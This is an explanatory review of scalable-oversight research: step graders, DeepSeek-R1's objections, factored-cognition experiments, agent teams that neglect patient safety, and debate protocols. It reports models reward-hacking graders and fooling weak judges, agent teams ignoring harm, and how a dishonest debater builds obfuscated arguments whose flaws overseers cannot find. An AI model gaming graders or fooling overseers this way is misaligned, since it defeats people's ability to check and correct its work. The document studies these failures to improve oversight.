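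The safety argument for grading steps doesn't depend on accuracy. An assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction can earn more reward by gradually changing what its users want. If people instead judge each action separately when it happens, the action earns no reward from any later change it causes in their preferences. School mathematics offers no opportunity for such manipulation, so the experiment could not test the argument.

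Lightman and colleagues trained only the grader, so their results concern the overseer's verdict and the whole system's output, not a learner's skill. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their best step grader, choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, got 78.2 per cent of 500 MATH problems right. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the step grader scored 72.9 per cent, the outcome grader 63.8 per cent and majority voting 61.3 per cent.

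The outcome grader had trained on about ten times as many solutions as the step grader, whose data included a large share of wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison by training smaller graders on the same solutions. Step labels worked better than outcome labels for every amount of data tested, although in this comparison the large step grader supplied the labels instead of people.

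They thought the amount of step data explained why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference. Their own results suggested that a small number of step labels is about as useful as a large number of outcome labels, and that step labels outperform outcome labels as their number grows. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so telling a grader where the first mistake occurs helps it much more than telling it that yet another solution is wrong.

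### DeepSeek's objections

By early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong reasoning model without grading the steps of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. For mathematics and programming, a rule-based system checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and a second reward with equal weight covered the format. With these rewards alone, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

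The finished model, R1, got 97.3 per cent on the same 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had used, without choosing among many solutions. This shows that a model can become very accurate at problems like these without anyone grading its steps. The comparison can't show which kind of reward a model learns more from, because R1 started from a different base model and had much more reinforcement learning.

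DeepSeek had tried process reward models, its name for step graders, early in the project, and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. School solutions come in tidy lines, but R1-Zero learned to try an approach, question it and start again.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
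- A model that trains against a learned grader will exploit the grader's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the grader takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still considered step graders good at ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. But it found that their benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computation. It also said that its failure did not mean the approach could not work.

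Outside evidence supports the second reason. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which step graders did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Ordinary language models, simply asked to criticise each step, did better than the graders.

On the third reason, DeepSeek wrote that reward hacking "inevitably" follows, but gave no figures for step graders. The case it documented was of a helpfulness grader, whose scores rose while the model got worse at programming. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) gives more direct evidence, from small models that learned to write nonsense or unnecessary steps when trained on step rewards.

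That can happen when the reward is the sum of the step scores, a common formula that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. If the grader gives every harmless step 0.9, and early steps count as much as late ones, a five-step solution earns 4.5 points. Adding five steps that contribute nothing raises the total to 9. The 2024 experiments reduced the problem by changing the reward so that padding could not raise the total without limit. Reward hacking is therefore a real drawback of step graders, but calling it inevitable is too strong.

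DeepSeek's decision may not be typical of the industry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that many people believe OpenAI used step graders to train its o1 and o3 models, but OpenAI has not published the method.

### New ways to check the reasoning

Rewards for final answers leave the problem that Uesato and colleagues had measured. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the language model Claude examined solutions by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found flawed reasoning in 26 per cent of those with correct answers. The researchers then used a step grader to discard the worse half of the correct solutions. This removed 66 per cent of the flawed ones, where discarding half at random would have removed 50 per cent. Out of 100 correct solutions, about 9 flawed ones would remain among the 50 kept:

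26 × (1 − 0.66) ≈ 9

9 ÷ 50 = 0.18

The share of flawed solutions therefore falls from 26 to 18 per cent, which is useful but far from a clean set.

Training on final answers can also make the reasoning worse. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), this training raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 44.6 to 76.0 per cent, but the share of solutions in which the final answer matched the conclusion of the written reasoning fell from 82.1 to 64.7 per cent. When the reward also covered the arithmetic in each step and the match between reasoning and answer, the model reached about the same accuracy, and its reasoning was better than before training.

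*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with checks that a program can run, such as whether a step returns the right type of value. A fixed check needs no step labels and is harder to exploit than a learned grader, so it avoids two of DeepSeek's objections, but only for properties that somebody can specify in advance. The faulty repair to the online shop would pass a type check, since a blank postcode is still text.

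*PRIME* (2026) used a strong language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check the logic of each solution as well as the answer. Compared with rewards for the answer alone, this raised average accuracy from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2 to 47.1 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. For Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, checking the process had hardly improved the final answers. However, the judge in *PRIME* was much larger than the models it was training, while overseers who split up tasks because they can't judge the whole are usually weaker than the model they are training.

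More recent work also strengthens the old finding that a grader can learn about steps from outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small language model to write an analysis of a solution before judging it, using 3,200 solutions labeled only by outcome. The grader scored 77.7 out of 100 on a test of finding mistaken steps, while two earlier graders trained on outcomes scored 45.3 and 41.5. The method still depends on the close connection between steps and answers in mathematics.

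In November 2025, DeepSeek went back to a trained grader for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, it trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and added a second check to catch faults that the verifier had made up. It rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its proofs before submitting them. As the proofs became harder to verify, DeepSeek used more computation to check them and trained the verifier on the results.

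As in iterated amplification, the model makes better judgements with extra help than it could alone, and then learns from them. DeepSeek provides that help through more checking, whereas iterated amplification has a person split up the question. DeepSeek also retrains a grader repeatedly, although having to do this had been one of its reasons for giving up step graders. But because the verifier assesses a complete proof, nobody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

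## Do workers who each see one part match one who sees the whole?

Iterated amplification and factored cognition both rely on teams. A model can learn something useful from such a team only if the team does good work.

Dividing a job can stop a team from putting related facts together. In the repair to the online shop's order page, one programmer may know that the shipping module relies on the "missing" value but never hear that a colleague is about to change it. Another programmer who sees a label with no postcode may leave it for whoever handles shipping.

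### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers write programs in relay to solve mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020, *Solving math problems by relay*). Each player worked for ten minutes in a shared notes document and a shared code window, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

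One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four. That sounds damning, but they spread their time thinly:

48 × 60 ÷ 40 = 72 minutes per problem

The average problem got about as much time as one person might have needed, which left little for reading other people's notes. Ought reported that some participants could not have solved these problems even working alone, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison with solo work. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

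The longest relay is more informative because a lack of total time can't explain its failure. Forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end. Every player could have read that line, but none had the time to understand the problem and the program well enough to see that it was wrong.

One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug was rarely self-contained. Ought found it helped when players used part of their turn to simplify the notes for the next person, wrote tests for sub-problems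 and kept a list of next steps.

Ought divided the work more strictly in Mosaic, a web application in which people answered a question through a tree of sub-questions. They mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, or about 12 times as long. Sessions lasted an hour, so the group finished few questions. Ought still expected its participants to learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice. It came to prefer limits on how much text a worker could read and write over time limits, which had made people frantic.

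Ought called all these experiments exploratory. They are good evidence that dividing a problem is inefficient for people who are new to working this way, but they show little about what a practised team could do.

### Reporting and leaving

Critics of factored cognition make the more general objection that a contributor who reports and leaves has to foresee which facts will matter later. Practice alone might not overcome this. Suppose the author of the shipping module sits in on a discussion of the order page. They have nothing to contribute until somebody proposes returning blank text, and then they object at once. If they had instead written a report on shipping that morning and gone home, the report would have helped only if it happened to mention the "missing" value.

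On this view, the different things one person knows are all available when they become relevant. A programmer who knows about shipping doesn't have to think about it all day, because the proposed edit will remind them of it. Engineering teams get some of the same benefit by talking constantly, until what their members know about the project overlaps heavily. Replacing ten such engineers with a hundred who each spend a tenth of the time would remove most of that overlap.

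The reply is that the particular decomposition is at fault, and a better one could pass on what the next worker needs. The shipping author's knowledge fits in one sentence: "shipping holds back any parcel whose postcode is missing". In a good decomposition, each part may take a lot of work, but workers on the other parts need only a short result from it. A system could also let workers ask earlier contributors follow-up questions. At the extreme, each worker could write down everything they had learned, which would lose little but take the next worker a long time to read.

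This reply answers the claim that division can't work in principle. But a good division is still hard to find, and it often becomes clear only after somebody has worked on the problem for a while. A programmer who has never thought about shipping won't know to ask about it. People working alone constantly revise their sub-questions as they learn, while a worker with a short turn can do so only a few times. So the objection is strongest for problems where most of the work is deciding what to ask.

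### A task that splits cleanly

Arithmetic avoids the difficulty, because its rules determine how to divide the problem. EleutherAI, an open research group, used arithmetic to test factored cognition with GPT-3, an early large language model. In one experiment, the model saw ten worked examples, then evaluated a new expression one step at a time. Given (3 + (7 − 2) × 4) × 2, it should write (3 + 5 × 4) × 2, then (3 + 20) × 2, then 23 × 2, and finally 46. In another condition, it had to give the answer directly.

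A second experiment, using functions defined in terms of other functions, came closer to dividing the work among separate workers. In one query, GPT-3 listed the values a calculation needed. It then worked them out in further queries and combined them in another.

| Depth of the problem | Expressions, in steps | Expressions, directly | Functions, divided | Functions, directly |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
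| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Decomposition made the model several times more accurate. Filling the same space with blanks did not help, so the extra computation from a longer answer does not explain the gain. Accuracy still fell quickly with depth, because one wrong step usually made the result wrong.

Nothing important gets lost between these steps, because whoever works out 7 − 2 needs to pass on only the 5. Similarly, each move in the million-step Towers of Hanoi solution required only the position and the previous move. On a set of word problems, where GPT-3 had to decide which calculations to do, it scored between 21 and 22 per cent whether or not it saw worked solutions. That is about what guessing would give, since each problem had five possible answers. EleutherAI suspected that the problems were badly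 written and that the solutions skipped the hardest steps, so the failure has more than one possible cause.

### Parallel and sequential work

Current systems often divide work among agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six tests, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had equal computation budgets, so a team could not score higher just by using more computation. In the simplest teams, agents worked independently and a program joined their results without checking them. Other teams had a coordinator, discussion among the agents, or both.

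The last two columns below show how much teams' success rates rose or fell relative to a single agent's. The complexity score, from 0 to 1, combines a task's difficulty with how much its steps depend on earlier ones.

| Task | Complexity | Single agent's success | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 0.41 | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 0.84 | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
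| Office tasks | 0.00 | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.41 | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 0.26 | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.42 | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's official filings while others looked at news and operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent working through the same material in order covered less of it. In the planning test, agents had to make objects in the video game Minecraft. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the only necessary work. The team's messages used up computation that the single agent spent on the task.

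The average effect of using a team, across all the tests and kinds of team, was −0.3 per cent. Like the pooled figure for part practice in people, this average depends on which tasks the researchers chose.

Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that sequential dependence matters more than complexity, because financial analysis and planning have nearly the same complexity score but opposite results. This is plausible, but they designed the score to reflect dependence, and here it evidently didn't. They also came up with their explanation after seeing the results, by reading records of the runs. Research on part practice had the same weakness.

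The structure of the task is the most likely reason that extra agents affected some tasks differently from others, though how well a single agent already did may explain part of the difference. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, and single agents were already above that level in planning. But command-line tasks match financial analysis almost exactly in both complexity and single-agent success, yet adding a coordinator made command-line results 19 per cent worse. Single agents also did almost as well at software repair as at planning, but results fell far less in repair. The tests also differed in the tools they provided, and the command-line and repair tests had only 20 tasks per system.

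The pattern broadly agrees with Naylor and Briggs's rule about interdependent parts, but the reasons differ. Their rule is about what learners gain from practice, but the agents learned nothing during these tests. A team did worse partly because communication used up its budget.

Communication also lets a team recover some of the performance lost by dividing the work. In software repair, where steps often depend on one another, independent agents did 15 per cent worse than a single agent, but a coordinator reduced the loss to 3 per cent. In planning, teams did at least 39 per cent worse than a single agent, whatever form of communication they used. Somebody practising one part of a task alone has no colleague to explain how it connects to the rest.

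The rule also favours division more strongly as complexity rises, provided the parts are independent. These tests can't confirm that, because the complexity score mixes difficulty with dependence between the parts. The 45 per cent threshold fits another piece of advice from human training, which is to use the whole task whenever the learner can make a reasonable attempt at it.

Larger teams also bring diminishing returns. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the text per agent and the total increased. These figures measure only the amount of text processed, so they don't show whether the larger teams built better applications.

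### When nobody checks the whole

Neither the human rule nor a budget for messages covers responsibility. Unlike a person practising alone, a member of a team can leave a problem to someone else.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to simulated consultancies and software teams. These groups met business goals better than single agents did but were worse at following the ethical standards set for the models. Agents working on narrow sub-problems dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole job, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

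Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach the safety goal. Even if it chose them perfectly, the average cost would be:

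(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, so a low safety score could reflect either careless work or a decision to save money.

In the basic team, a manager split the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. The coders could not message one another, but they shared a workspace and could run the complete program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's program did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

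Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Another model read the records of each run and checked whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

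The next table compares other arrangements with the basic team, using results averaged across the models. The last column shows how much of each gain disappears when a statistical analysis controls for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
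| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the finished program and was allowed to change any file. The safety document stated the requirements for the whole system, and the manager wrote it before dividing the work. Together they most reliably brought teams back to the level of single agents, including those explicitly told that they were responsible for safety. The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant.

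These results are relevant to the hope that dividing a task better could give workers the context they lack. The document gave every coder that context and helped, but it didn't lead them to test the complete program more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules. Giving one coder the authority to act on the whole program helped more than the document did.

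Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole did not reliably close the gap. Neither did telling them to report concerns to the manager, nor having reviewers check each coder's work, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the complete system.

The statistical analysis does not prove that more testing caused the safer results. For instance, a cautious team might both test more and treat more patients. The model that labelled the behaviour had access to how each run had ended, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The experiment with the safety lead is stronger evidence because Srinivasan and colleagues changed that arrangement themselves.

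In a second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, of which 45 were misinformation. Any list therefore included at least five false articles, or 10 per cent, so no program could meet the safety goal of 5 per cent. Teams again tended to score lower on safety than single agents. The lead and document together again worked best, though a gap of 8 points remained with Opus 4.6. But testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. On ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead also helped where there was a clear gap, which was mainly with Opus 4.1.

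All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently. Among these models, greater capability did not reliably make teams safer. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task. An evaluator who tested it only as a single agent, or as a team on only one of these tasks, could not have predicted both results.

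## Can every step pass inspection while the whole is wrong?

Srinivasan and colleagues could score the sepsis programs because they knew which of the 100 patients were ill. An overseer without such a record has to judge the work by inspecting it, which in decomposition-based oversight means inspecting its parts. Bad work can pass because nobody caught a false step, or because every step is true but the steps together don't establish the conclusion.

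The repair to the online shop's order page had a gap of this kind, because the reviewer confirmed nothing about the rest of the program. Suppose the programmer had also stated, for each of 100 other modules, that it did not rely on the "missing" value. That would close the gap, but the statement about the shipping module would be false, and the reviewer would have to find it among 99 true ones.

Checking each step more carefully can expose a false statement but not a gap. For example, a question might ask for every number whose square is four times the number. A solution that correctly calculates 4 × 4 = 16 and answers "4" contains no mistake, but it leaves out 0. The grading instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) have a separate label for incomplete solutions. The label also covers solutions that give an example when the question asks for a minimum, without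 proving that nothing smaller works. Graders usually attach it to the whole solution rather than to a step.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check proofs, treats some omissions as false steps. If a proof should cover all positive numbers but covers only whole ones, annotators mark as incorrect the step that states the result. An overseer can catch a gap this way if the solution states which cases it covers and someone compares them with the cases it needed to cover.

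### One judge for each step

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see only one step can judge a whole argument. An Ought staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. In either case, they argued for the claim using subclaims backed by short quotations from the review. Another person who had read the review added quotations that counted against each step.

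The judges did not see the review or the other steps. Some read a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others read the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Judges therefore inspected the link between the parts and the whole as one of the steps.

At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and passed the step if that figure was above a threshold. The main claim passed only if every step did.

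| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The main claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judging separate steps gave a real but modest improvement over rejecting every claim, which would have scored 51 per cent. It also rejected more than half of the true claims. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that subclaims helped.

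Even these figures are inflated, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the results. Three other settings for the separate steps gave accuracies between 55 and 67 per cent. The last row used the first percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate. Each claim received about 32 estimates across its steps, and one well below 23 per cent was usually enough to reject it, so the verdict depended heavily on the most sceptical judge.

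Ought examined the mistakes under a setting in which a single sceptic had less influence. Nine false claims passed, and in eight the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected that excitement to the politics. The person arguing against the claim could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review described the gap.

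Short quotations also removed context. One review called some activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support a claim that they were in high school. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. The limit also made true claims harder to support, because a review can make it clear that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. Ought proposed using larger arguments with simpler steps and letting critics write rebuttals in their own words, but did not test these changes.

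### Flaws that nobody can locate

Ought's arguments averaged about four steps, so judges could inspect all of them. With 100 steps and time to inspect only ten, chosen at random, the chance of including a single false step is:

10 ÷ 100 = 0.1

The inspector also has to recognise the mistake. If that happens half the time, the chance of catching it falls to 5 per cent.

Debate is meant to direct the inspector to the step that needs checking. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. In recursive versions, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent chooses one to dispute, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for the human to settle. If an argument has 1,024 steps and each round halves the part in dispute,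 an opponent who knows where the flaw is can reach it in ten rounds, while one who has to guess in every round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose flaw the opponent couldn't locate. They call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault.

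A debater can use formal logic to construct an argument whose false step is hard to find. Suppose the debater has to defend a false conclusion F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because it leads from a true statement to a false one. So exactly one of the claims is false, but finding it requires knowing whether A is true.

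The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and the chance that any particular one is false is:

1 ÷ 2⁷ ≈ 0.008

Every claim is then more than 99 per cent likely to be true, although the conclusion they support is certainly false.

People can know that an argument contains a flaw without being able to find it. Suppose someone argues that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime. They could claim that it has no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to 89, the last number that needs checking. Eight of these nine statements are true, and a few minutes of division would expose the false one. Barnes and Christiano instead use RSA-2048, a number designed to be too large to factor. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but exposing the false statement would require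 finding a factor.

They don't expect that example to defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments worried them more. The honest ones were also long, depended on nearly every step, and often required the judge to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step. In both cases, one debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there must be one somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is right.

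Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes. For example, if a robust argument has 100 steps and its conclusion fails only when at least 20 are false, ten random checks will include a false step about 90 per cent of the time when the conclusion is wrong. They thought many important decisions have no argument of either kind, and that this problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

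Checking every step of a fully written-out argument would avoid the search. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version humans can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. Human experts similarly struggle to spell out judgments based on intuition from many cases.

### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply removes the need to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two AI systems different jobs. A prover answers the question, and an estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The debate then proceeds in rounds:

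1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The rules reward the prover for correctly predicting how these new probabilities conflict with the earlier one, and penalise a wrong prediction.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

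The prover also gets a reward at the start that depends on how well its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a claim splits once into 100 subclaims, all of which must be true, and that neither system can locate the one that is false. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 99 per cent and still give the main claim a probability of zero, because it expects exactly one subclaim to fail. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 99 per cent is too low, it gains 0.01 when the human finds the subclaim true and loses 0.99 when the human finds it false. Its average gain is:

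0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Saying that 99 per cent is too high also gives an average of zero, so the prover gains nothing from a flaw that it can't locate either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator if it can answer all the subclaims and the argument doesn't depend too delicately on them. They also prove that for any strategy a dishonest prover adopts, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that limits the prover's average reward according to how often the prover's answers are right. Under these conditions, the prover does best by answering almost all questions correctly.

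The guarantee against dishonesty holds on average across questions, so the judge may still be misled on some of them. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one using the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter, so training would have to find the estimator another way. The limit on the estimator's size also grows eightfold with each subclaim added to a round. Ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion, so in practice each round can have only a few.

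### Arguments that depend on every step

The condition about delicate arguments is called stability. It requires that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is small, some subclaims' answers can be wrong without changing the conclusion.

Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and 66 out of 99 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4:

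66 ÷ 17 ≈ 3.9

If the conclusion instead requires 100 subclaims to be true, a single false one makes it fail. If exactly one is false and it is equally likely to be any of them, each has only a 1 per cent chance of being false, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

The assurance about the shop's 100 modules has this form, and so do many mathematical proofs. If a prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but the protocol still can't tell honest arguments of this kind from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and saving debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by how they had defined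 stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter more to the conclusion, so he doesn't need to know which one is false. The process repeats with the chosen subclaim until a human judges the last one.

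If Alice's answer is wrong, one debate catches it with a probability of at least 1 ÷ ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, the probability is at least:

1 ÷ 4³ = 1 ÷ 64

Repeating the debate about 147 times would then catch a wrong answer at least 90 per cent of the time, however many subclaims there were. If every round had 99 subclaims that all had to be true, the guaranteed chance of catching it in a single debate would fall to 1 in 970,299, no better than picking a final step at random. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each question separately.

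Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgements and cannot use information about how people reach them. Any protocol with this limit will therefore have difficulty with arguments in which every step must hold. The proof does not rule out methods that use more information about human judgement, but Li and colleagues doubt that techniques for looking inside a computer program would work on people.

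### Attempts to train the debaters

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first complete attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on long reading-comprehension questions, and stronger language models judged the final subclaims. The estimator's probabilities did not improve consistently, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50 per cent.

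Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in practice, and say that scale doesn't explain it. Their evidence is too weak to rule out scale, because the 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed during training and the largest model trained for only 120 iterations. They also used shallow debates and no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test the protocol's main purpose. They do not regard the results as a refutation. But the experiment shows that a reward for exposing bad estimates may not teach a model to split claims sensibly.

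Another criticism, from *How to Avoid Debate*, is that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful. The paper proposes methods with a single prover instead. Li and colleagues point out that even without a second debater, one of the paper's main results still requires a computation that can tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers.

### Adding a check of the whole

Checking the complete work would catch some failures that inspecting the parts cannot. In the shop, somebody could run the whole program with a blank postcode and see whether it printed a label. That check works because a person can recognise a bad label without understanding the repair. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for tasks where people cannot directly judge what an AI system does. On such a task, an overseer can't fix a flawed decomposition by asking for a direct judgement.

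A whole-task check by somebody who can't tell good work from bad may only look like a safeguard. Suppose that 100 repairs have passed every part check, and ten of them are unsafe. A final reviewer who rejects a fifth of the repairs, without being able to tell which are unsafe, will on average accept 72 safe ones and eight unsafe ones:

8 ÷ (72 + 8) = 0.1

The share of unsafe repairs is still 10 per cent, although the reviewer has thrown away 18 good ones.

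Training against such a judge can make matters worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which a model solved competition mathematics problems and a weaker language model judged the complete solutions. The judge's scores kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and fell as the model learned to fool the judge. When a second model criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy levelled off at a higher peak, closing about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

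A weak judge of the whole can therefore become more useful with help. But the critics learned to sway the judge with capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors, and the researchers had to limit the length of the critiques to stop accuracy from collapsing. The researchers could detect this problem because mathematics has definite answers, and they expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise in subjective work. In *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate helped more than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

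Reading the whole doesn't replace checking the steps, either. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) notes that judging a proof as one piece of text often hides subtle mistakes. Its method expands each step into a more detailed derivation of the same result and treats the step as suspect if that can't be done. This can expose a missing reason inside a step, but it would not reveal that a proof whose steps are all valid answers only half of the question.

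Sometimes an overseer can judge one property of the whole without judging all of it. Someone who can't follow the algebra can still see that a question requires all solutions and that the answer gives no argument that its list is complete. For the shop, the overseer could require that no parcel leaves without a postcode and test the finished program for that alone, but somebody has to think of the requirement first.
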